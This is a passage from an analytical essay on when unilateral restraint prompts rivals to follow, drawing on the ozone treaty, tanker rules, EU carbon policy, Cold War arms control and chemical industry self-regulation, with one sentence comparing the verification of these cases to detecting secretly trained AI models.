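But only a law could create this market, and the law had to be international to keep European producers from selling cheap CFCs in the meantime. DuPont's support for a treaty depended on assurances that it would give the Europeans no advantage. The European producers suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty so that it could profit from a secret breakthrough.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed the United States and 22 other countries to cut their production and imports of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to stop buying products made with CFCs from them. Dugoua argues that these terms made the treaty binding because they deterred free-riding and prevented leakage. A country outside the treaty would have trouble buying CFCs from the main producing countries and selling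 refrigerators to their citizens.

Early in 1988, DuPont still resisted going further, telling American senators that severe cuts would be unwarranted. In March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. The company did not say when, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, but Glas's *Du Pont's position on CFCs* later gave the date as the turn of the century.

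DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had argued internally that if the company did not announce its withdrawal from CFCs first, a competitor would. A manager at ICI, a competitor, did not see much of a sacrifice in the withdrawal, saying it had been clear for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

A year later, the European Community's environment ministers met expecting to approve an 85 percent cut by the end of the century, but agreed to a complete ban instead. The Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer* reports that diplomats said the Community wanted to lead the world towards total cuts. In 1990, the treaty's members adopted a full phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 text only a partial solution and credits later developments with making it effective. DuPont's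 pledge showed governments that a phase-out was feasible, but the new scientific evidence would have pushed them in the same direction even without the pledge.

### Were the substitutes already there?

If producers had substitutes for CFCs ready before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty only required what they were about to do anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, believed that the treaty prompted the search for substitutes.

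Dugoua tested the two accounts by counting American patents that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes. There were few such patents before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, they increased about 400 percent relative to patents on chemicals with similar industrial uses but no effect on ozone. A second method of building the comparison group gave an increase of about 135 percent.

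The timing of the increase in patenting is more informative than its size, because a company that already had a finished invention would have rushed to patent it before a competitor did once the treaty made it valuable. Dugoua found no such jump in the first months, only a steady climb that became statistically significant in 1989. This fits what company officials were saying in March 1988, when they estimated that alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

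The treaty's effect on patents cannot be separated from that of the scientific news that arrived six months later, which made much stricter rules likely. A chemical company reading the panel's report in 1988 had good reason to expect a ban with or without the 1987 treaty. Dugoua also checked whether consumer pressure might be responsible, and found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that never went into consumer products.

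Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation still holds, since it never required DuPont to have finished substitutes. DuPont backed the treaty because it expected to be good at developing them. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, and DuPont had a list of promising ones by the late 1970s, but it did not know how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, or how to adapt existing equipment to them. Smith finds that DuPont's research spending on substitutes rose to the company's normal level only in 1988, once the treaty had assured it of a market.

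Its expectations were only partly right. Electronics companies, which had been among its most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Congress taxed the windfall from the shrinking supply of CFCs and then limited several substitutes.

### Oil tankers: a rule at the harbor entrance

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. In August 1990, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required every new tanker calling at American ports to have a double hull, so that a grounding or collision might pierce the outer hull without releasing the cargo. The act phased older single-hulled tankers out of those ports between 1995 and 2015.

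A double hull takes more steel and leaves less room for oil. American importers bore part of the cost in higher freight rates. But the rule did not put American shipowners at a disadvantage to foreign ones on these routes, because it applied to any ship that entered the port, whatever its flag.

Suppose a double hull costs a tanker's owner 4 a year. A double-hulled tanker can go anywhere, so it takes the best-paid cargo on offer and earns 110 a year, while a single-hulled tanker, which cannot enter American ports, earns 105. The second hull is worth buying even if the ship spends most of its life elsewhere. As single-hulled ships crowd into the remaining ports, freight rates there fall. If those ships end up earning only 100, the second hull brings in 10 for a cost of 4. The United States was the world's largest oil importer, so few owners ordering a ship to last 25 years could ignore it.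 Since the hull is part of the ship, every other port on its route got the protection too.

In March 1992, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that regulates shipping, adopted a similar rule for new tankers worldwide. The organization allowed an alternative design that the United States did not accept, and gave older ships more time to comply.

This comes closer to a proven match than anything in the ozone case. The United States had asked other maritime countries in 1973 and again in 1978 to require double bottoms, a weaker version of the same idea, and they had refused both times. The *Exxon Valdez* spill alarmed everyone, but earlier large spills in Europe had not changed these countries' minds. In 1990, for the first time, they also faced an American law that would take effect whether they agreed or not.

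That law gave them a new worry, because ships barred from the United States would go elsewhere. When the European Commission proposed a faster phase-out in 2000, after the *Erika* broke up off Brittany, it warned that old single-hulled tankers would move to European waters as the American deadlines passed. The first mover's rule thus made inaction more dangerous for everyone else, whereas in Hoel's model a rival can do less once the first mover does more.

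The European Union later used the same method. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the EU barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports in October 2003. The International Maritime Organization brought forward its worldwide deadlines two months later.

### Carbon: free allowances and a retreat over flights

Since 2005, the EU's emissions trading system has required power stations and factories to hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and has capped the number of allowances. No other large economy had a comparable system when it began, and industry warned that production would move abroad.

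Economists had forecast some of that leakage with computer models of world trade. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 such studies in 2014 and found that the forecasts ranged from 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent.

Studies of observed trade and emissions found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, found no evidence in trade data that the system had shifted production abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, compared the same companies' emissions inside and outside Europe between 2007 and 2014 and found no sign that the companies had moved emissions abroad. The Kyoto Protocol may have caused more leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, estimated that countries with binding targets imported about 8 percent more carbon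 embodied in goods from countries without such targets.

The two kinds of estimate differ partly because they concern different policies. The models usually assume a substantial carbon price that companies pay in full. In practice, allowances sold for less than €10 in most years from 2012 to 2017, and factories exposed to foreign competition got most of theirs free. A company that closed its European plant would have lost those free allowances, so it had a reason to stay.

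The models also include an effect that the statistical studies cannot detect, which is that when Europe burns less coal and oil, their world price falls and other countries burn more. The lower price affects every company and industry at once, so comparing them does not reveal it. Relocation can also take years to appear, because a steelmaker does not abandon a working furnace over one expensive year, though it may choose another continent when the furnace needs replacing. The studies are therefore good evidence that a low carbon price caused little leakage while companies were shielded from much of the cost, but weaker evidence about the later prices of €60 to €100.

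In 2012 the EU tried to extend the system to all flights landing or taking off in Europe, including the part of the journey outside European airspace. Airports can turn away airlines that do not comply, just as ports can turn away ships. Airlines were to receive most of their allowances free, so the charge would have added only a few euros to the price of a long-distance ticket. Yet China forbade its airlines to take part without government approval, Chinese orders for Airbus aircraft were thrown into doubt, and Congress passed a law allowing the American government to bar its own airlines from taking part.

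In November 2012, the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents, and has repeatedly extended the exemption since. Flights within Europe still had to comply. In 2016, the United Nations aviation body agreed on a much weaker worldwide scheme, under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth in their own emissions.

Tanker owners had mostly registered their ships in countries such as Liberia and Panama, which had little to threaten the United States with. China, by contrast, could threaten to stop buying European aircraft. To enforce its rule, the EU would also have had to ground foreign airlines, and their governments could have grounded European airlines in return.

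### The border charge

The EU's second attempt applies to goods. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon released in making them. The charge is linked to the price of European carbon allowances, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

The charge starts small because it rises only as European factories lose their free allowances. Suppose making a product releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, exactly the European benchmark, and an allowance costs €80. The importer owes about €4 for 2026, when 2.5 percent of free allowances are phased out, and €160 for 2034, when all of them are.

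The deduction gives an exporting country a reason to adopt its own carbon price, since it then keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. That reason is weaker when the EU buys only a small share of the country's output. Suppose a country makes 10 million tonnes of this product a year and sells a tenth of it to the EU. At the full rate, its exporters would lose €160 million a year to the charge. To keep that money through a general carbon price, the government would have to charge its own producers €1.6 billion a year. It might prefer to price only what goes to Europe, or to send Europe its cleanest output and sell the rest elsewhere. Unlike a double hull, which stays with the ship on every route, a clean steelworks can supply Europe while the country's other plants remain as they are.

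Several exporting countries have adopted or extended carbon prices since the EU proposed its carbon charge on imports in 2021. India created a market for industrial emissions credits in 2023, and at the end of 2024 Brazil passed a law to set up an emissions market. In 2025, China added steel, cement and aluminium to its national market, and Türkiye passed a law to create one. Britain, which already had a carbon price, agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking its market with the EU's, which would exempt its exporters from the charge. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization instead.

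Few of these moves clearly count as matches. China had announced in 2017 that its market would eventually cover heavy industry, and its allowances have sold for a small fraction of the European price. Türkiye is a better candidate, because Europe is its largest export market and its officials have cited the charge as a reason to act. But it too had begun preparing an emissions market before 2021. Importers do not have to buy the certificates for 2026 until February 2027, so any government that had responded by late 2026 did so before anyone had paid the charge.

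### Free-riding or domestic conflict?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free-riding explains much of this. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argued that governments adopt climate policies, or fail to, mainly because of domestic conflicts between those who would gain and those who would lose. Coal companies and their workers fight a carbon price whatever China does, and a government that depends on their support doesn't adopt one. On this view, countries acted without waiting for a treaty to prevent free-riding, and did not systematically adjust their policies in response to other countries.

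Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that this evidence does not count against free-riding, because the standard models do not predict that countries will copy one another or that they will do nothing without an agreement. Hoel's model supports their reply, since it predicts that each country will do something, but too little, and that countries will never match one another.

The reply defends the theory, but if free-riding and domestic conflict both predict modest, uncoordinated efforts, then such efforts are not evidence for free-riding either. Aklin and Mildenberger made this point themselves, and they maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Distinguishing the theories would require testing whether a country does less because another has done more. The studies of European leakage did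 not test this, because they measured where companies produced, and a government can relax its policy without any factory moving.

Evidence from public opinion weakly suggests that a first move can help. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten countries with large emissions and found that only unconditional pledges by one country raised support for more ambitious policies in others. This counts somewhat against the view that a first mover should make its offer conditional, although voters can approve of a policy without it becoming law.

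The ozone case also shows how domestic conflict and fear of free-riding can combine. American producers opposed further rules at home because foreign competitors would escape them. The largest producer dropped its opposition once a treaty seemed likely to bind those competitors too. To predict whether rival countries will follow, a government therefore needs to know which companies in those countries would gain from the rule.

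### What the successful cases had in common

| First move | Could the first mover shut holdouts out of a market? | Was there a cheap substitute? | Were there few producers? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | Only from sales at home | Yes | Yes | A few similar bans and a 30 percent cut in the European Community |
| US double-hull rule, 1990 | Yes | A known design at moderate extra cost | No | A worldwide rule within two years |
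| EU charge on foreign flights, 2012 | In law, but rivals could retaliate | No | No | Refusal, then a weaker worldwide scheme |
| EU border carbon charge, 2026 | Yes, for goods sold in Europe | For some goods | No | Several new carbon prices, for mixed reasons |

The Montreal Protocol's members moved together, so it does not belong in the table. It covered few producers, and its trade rules let it close its market to outsiders. Cheap substitutes came later, and Dugoua's patent counts suggest this was largely because the treaty had made them worth inventing.

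A cheap substitute for CFCs was not enough to make rivals follow. In 1978 it was available to every European company that filled spray cans, but most European governments still settled for a partial cut. They had large CFC producers to protect, and it cost those producers nothing to keep selling CFCs for spray cans.

EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) lists only five American companies that made CFCs in bulk, a group small enough to organize quickly against the EPA in 1980. Because there were so few producers, DuPont's change of mind also removed a large part of the industry's resistance. There were far too many tanker owners for any one of them to have that effect, but the American tanker rule spread anyway.

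Closing a market was the most effective of the three, but only where those shut out could not retaliate. The United States could turn away a Liberian ship at little risk. Europe had as much legal control over its airports, but it backed down within a year because the excluded airlines belonged to countries that bought European aircraft and received European flights.

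## Can restraint be seen and trusted? Arms control

Two governments in an arms race can't shut each other out of a market, as the United States did with single-hulled tankers, and no court will enforce their promises, so each has to judge from what it can see whether the other is holding back. The psychologist Charles Osgood thought one side could still begin to reverse the race by holding back first, and he explained how in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

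### Osgood's method

Osgood told a Harvard student group in October 1961 that every military move in the Cold War brought a matching one from the other side, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He hoped the two sides would match each other's steps to reduce tension in the same way, and he called his method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

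In Osgood's scheme, one side announces a small concession in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of easing tension, and invites the other to reply in some form. It then makes the concession whether or not the other side has agreed to anything. If the other side replies, the next concession is larger. Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also call for scientific and economic gestures as well as military ones, and for patience, because the first mover must continue for a considerable time even without a reply. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate against an attack. Osgood's examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases and altering the American early warning system so that it worked in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

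Starting small limits what the first mover can lose. Suppose a side that makes a concession of size *s* loses *s* and its rival gains 2*s*, so each side gains *s* when both make one. A side that concedes 15 at once and gets nothing back loses 15. If it instead concedes 1, then 2, 4 and 8, and stops as soon as the rival fails to reciprocate, it loses at most 1 overall. For example, if the rival reciprocates the first three concessions but not the fourth, the first mover gains 7 and then loses 8.

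But a rival that means to cheat gains most by answering the small steps and then cheating on the big one. In the example, it would finish with 23, compared with 15 if it answered all four. Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, cites a similar objection from Nicholas Wheeler, that GRIT has no mechanism to keep a rival trustworthy as the stakes and temptation grow. In an arms race, the loss from a single betrayal could also exceed the gains from all the earlier steps. Bidgood notes that when Osgood restated his method in 1980, with ten criteria, he put much more weight on protecting the first mover from a rival that defects.

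Osgood's first mover needs a step that it can take back and a way to see what the rival does in return. Governments have made first moves with and without these advantages:

| First move | Could the first mover undo it quickly? | Could it check the rival's compliance? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, June 1963 | Yes | Yes, from a distance | A treaty within seven weeks |
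| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | No, once it had destroyed its stocks | No | A treaty in 1972, and a secret Soviet programme |
| Soviet halt to all nuclear tests, August 1985 | Yes | Yes, except for very small tests | The US kept testing |
| US withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, September 1991 | In part | Hardly | Similar Soviet pledges after eight days |
| US pledge not to destroy satellites with missiles in tests, April 2022 | Yes | Yes | Pledges from allies, but not from China, India or Russia |

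### Kennedy's halt to testing

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying that he did this "to make clear our good faith". The United States gave up little, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and American scientists could still test underground. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, so a breach would have been obvious.

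Five days later, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. This gave up little, since both countries were by then relying more on missiles. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two governments, and on 25 July they initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In the following months, both sides announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. According to Russia Matters, the two sides did not negotiate these steps in detail.

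The treaty benefited both countries and everyone who would have breathed the fallout. It also gave both countries an advantage over newer nuclear powers, because the two had already learned what they could from hundreds of explosions. France and China refused to sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere later in the decade.

The exchange had faded by autumn. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought it had worked too well. Moscow started making offers of its own, and Washington had to answer them or lose the new mood. West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, an election year was approaching, and the administration did not want further deals. A first mover that succeeds may thus find its rival asking for more restraint than it meant to offer.

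### Did the halt cause the treaty?

Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), argues that it did, by breaking through the mistrust that had kept the two governments from pursuing shared interests. The order of events casts some doubt on this view. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962 that the time had come to end nuclear tests for good, according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). When Kennedy announced the halt, he also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, so the Soviet government had agreed to negotiate before it heard of his concession.

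CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three stopped late that year, after a rush of last-minute tests. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union broke it.

Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, separates methods that change how rivals see each other, such as GRIT, from those that wait for a "ripe moment", when both sides find the deadlock painful and can see a way out. The 1963 treaty certainly came at such a moment. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits it to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis the previous October and to Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race.

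The crisis does not explain everything, though, because the talks were still stuck over inspections in the spring of 1963. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismometer, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Khrushchev would allow two or three. A ban that left out underground tests avoided this dispute. Khrushchev had rejected such a ban in 1962, but he accepted one three weeks after the speech. He also told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, but the negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so his praise is weak evidence of the speech's effect. The speech most likely made it easier for him to accept a treaty that he already had strong reasons to want. The halt itself, which stopped nothing then under way, probably mattered less than the rest of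 the speech.

The episode is also a poor test of Osgood's full method. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, including a copy sent by someone in Ann Arbor, but that doesn't show Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said much later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

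### A treaty that nobody could check

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a centre for cancer research. The United States could spare these weapons because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and because it kept its nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing.

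The Soviet Union had insisted on a combined ban on chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971, sixteen months after Nixon's announcement, it accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, opened for signature in April 1972.

At about the same time, the Soviet government began greatly expanding its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected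 in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The timing suggests that the Soviet expansion exploited American restraint. It came soon after the Americans had ended their program, when any effort would put the Soviet Union far ahead. But Soviet work on biological weapons had begun in the 1920s, long before there was any American restraint to exploit, and leading Soviet biologists had their own reason to press for money in the early 1970s, since genetic engineering was opening up new possibilities.

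Soviet officials also seem not to have believed that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after he defected that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If Soviet leaders believed these reports, they thought they were keeping up with a rival.

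The programme also gained the Soviet Union little at American expense. The Soviet Union could not use a hidden weapon to frighten anyone into concessions, and the United States could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. A Soviet programme would almost certainly have existed without Nixon's decision. It is harder to say whether it would have grown so large, because a fully operating American programme would have given the Soviet military another argument for expanding its own.

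The lack of inspections thus did harm by keeping the Americans from seeing that the Soviet Union was cheating and the Soviet Union from seeing that the Americans were complying.

### A halt that the other side watched and did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, on 6 August 1985. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He then extended it several times even though the United States had not joined, much as Osgood had advised. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing after two American tests in February 1987.

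American officials said at first that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of testing and would lose little by pausing, and that nobody could verify a ban. The first objection weakened as the months passed, and the second weakened in July 1986, when an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. President Reagan's government still refused to stop testing, for reasons that more trust in the Soviet Union would not have changed. It wanted to develop new warheads and an X-ray laser for missile defence powered by a nuclear explosion, and it held that the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

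The halt had some effect on Congress. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to forbid most tests for a year, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991, and the following year Congress imposed a nine-month halt on the United States. By then the Cold War was over, so this was probably not a response to the 1985 halt. In the short run, the Soviet Union gained goodwill abroad but went without test results for a year and a half while the United States kept testing.

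### Large cuts with almost no checking

Tactical nuclear weapons are designed for use on or near a battlefield, and include artillery shells, short-range missiles and naval bombs. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar pledges on 5 October. Together, the two countries withdrew many thousands of warheads. They signed no treaty, agreed on no inspections and never exchanged a full account of what they had destroyed.

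This was a far bigger first step than Osgood recommended. Although a navy can load bombs back onto a ship, it cannot quickly replace a dismantled shell. Even so, the reply came in eight days.

One reason is that the weapons had become a burden to the countries that held them. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, describes a US Joint Staff study that recommended scrapping nuclear artillery because it was expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were more accurate. Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s. In August 1991, a failed coup against Gorbachev convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat. Thousands of small warheads were spread across a country that was breaking up, and Moscow had at least as much reason as Washington to collect them.

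Bush also had a good idea of how Gorbachev would respond before his announcement, because he telephoned him first, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*. Gorbachev was somewhat cautious but positive, and approved a public statement that Bush was optimistic about the Soviet response. A private call like this takes little effort and removes much of the risk of going first. Competing firms may not have that option, since a court could treat the call as evidence of an agreement.

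The lack of verification caused trouble later. American officials have complained that Russia never finished its promised cuts, and outside estimates put Russia's tactical warheads at well over a thousand and America's at about two hundred. In a case study by Matthew Costlow, the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) lists the 1991 initiatives as an example of the "pernicious effects" of arms control on extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons. The complaint that Russia kept more is fair, but if the American military had little use for most of what it gave up, Russia's failure to finish did not make the American cuts a mistake.

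### A pledge about satellites

In April 2022, the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Such tests leave debris that can threaten other satellites for decades. The 16 destructive anti-satellite tests of all kinds since 1968 have produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to figures in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Russia had destroyed one of its own dead satellites as recently as November 2021.

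The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", and it is, because radars in several countries track the debris. But the United States could reverse the pledge with an announcement. It kept its missiles and the right to test them as long as they hit nothing, and having destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, it already knew that its weapons worked. Because its companies and agencies owned more than half of all working satellites, it stood to gain the most from cleaner orbits, like the large firm in Olson's theory that pays for a collective good alone.

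Within a month, Canada joined the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had followed by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), and Australia, France and Switzerland by the end of the year. *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023) adds the Netherlands, Austria and Italy. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts 34 countries besides the United States.

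None of these countries had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, so their pledges to refrain hardly count as matches. Besides the United States, only China, India and Russia had done so. In December 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution against such tests, with China and Russia opposed and India abstaining (SpaceNews, 2023). There is no public sign that any of the three has since taken the pledge. China and Russia want a treaty against weapons in space, and the Stimson Center notes that the United States had long opposed their draft without offering an alternative. A ban on testing alone would also favor countries that have finished their tests over those that want to do more.

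The pledge may still make the next test more embarrassing for whoever carries it out, but a few years without a test would not prove this. There were sixteen tests between 1968 and 2022, or about one every three and a half years. If tests came at random at that rate, a four-year gap would occur about 30 percent of the time even without a pledge.

### Why the visible, reversible steps did no better

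Rivals' replies depended more on what they wanted for themselves than on how visible or reversible the restraint was. Judged by visibility and reversibility alone, Gorbachev's halt of 1985 should have done about as well as Kennedy's, and Bush's withdrawal of 1991 should have failed, but neither happened. Khrushchev wanted relief from the arms race, and in 1991 Gorbachev needed his scattered warheads under control. Reagan wanted new weapons, and China and Russia did not want to limit their means of attacking satellites, on which the United States depended far more than they did. These are only a few cases, and it is easy to say after the event that a government must have wanted whatever it agreed to. But in at least two of them the motive was visible beforehand, since Khrushchev's letter came before Kennedy's halt and Reagan's weapons programmes came before Gorbachev's.

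Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, made a related criticism of Osgood and his allies in the 1960s. He argued that they treated the Cold War as a misunderstanding that good will could clear up, when it was also a conflict of national interests and millions of workers owed their jobs to the arms race.

Verification mattered more to whether a promise lasted. Neither superpower has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since signing the 1963 treaty, while the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty for nearly two decades. The lack of inspections did less damage to the 1991 promises because each side had its own reasons to do most of what it had promised. Rivals can easily see that a firm has delayed a release, just as states can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, but an AI model trained in secret is harder to detect, as a biological weapons laboratory is.

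Being able to reverse a pause in testing mainly limits a country's loss if its rival never joins. In 1987, the Soviet Union was testing again within weeks of giving up on the United States. But a rival that does join can also resume testing, and it may have prepared to do so. When the Soviet Union ended the earlier pause in September 1961, it carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States was not ready and needed nearly eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. In 1963, the American military chiefs therefore supported the treaty only on the condition that laboratories and test sites be kept ready, so that the country could resume quickly if the other side did.

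## Does moving first cost a firm its customers? Other industries

Unlike a government that holds back in an arms race, a company that holds back can lose customers. Whether a careless rival profits from that restraint depends partly on who can punish the rival. In the American chemical industry, almost nobody punished careless companies. Nuclear operators had to answer to an insurer and a regulator, while pharmacies that sold cigarettes and companies that sold facial recognition to the police faced little more than bad publicity.

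### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. According to industry polls, people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies shared the blame.

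In 1989, the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a member for ignoring the codes but had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes.

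To find out whether members kept their promise, King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business, and measured how much each company improved each year.

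Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990 while members' did not, perhaps because the programme had turned critics' attention to companies outside it.

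Companies chose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. In a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticized King and Lenox's main estimate for not correcting for this. Their published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), corrected for it, partly by using conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent between 1988 and 2001, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

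The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favorable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 0.7 to 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. If both results are right, members may have worked hardest to prevent the kinds of failures that get news coverage.

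They had good reason to, because an accident at one company hurts the others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied share prices after 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000. The harm to other companies in the industry grew after Bhopal and shrank once Responsible Care began. The programme thus seems to have protected the industry's reputation during years when it did not measurably speed up members' pollution cuts. A company that joined to protect that reputation could get much of what it wanted without becoming cleaner.

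### What outside auditors changed

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry responding to the criticism by citing a modernized management system and a security programme with outside verification. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

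Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

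A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether its emissions were low. The programme also had less left to add. By 2002, American law already covered 75 percent of its original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his study with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies don't support this claim for emissions or accidents. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists nearly 1,200 audited plants and a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures don't show that the audits helped.

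### Nuclear power: each operator a hostage of the others

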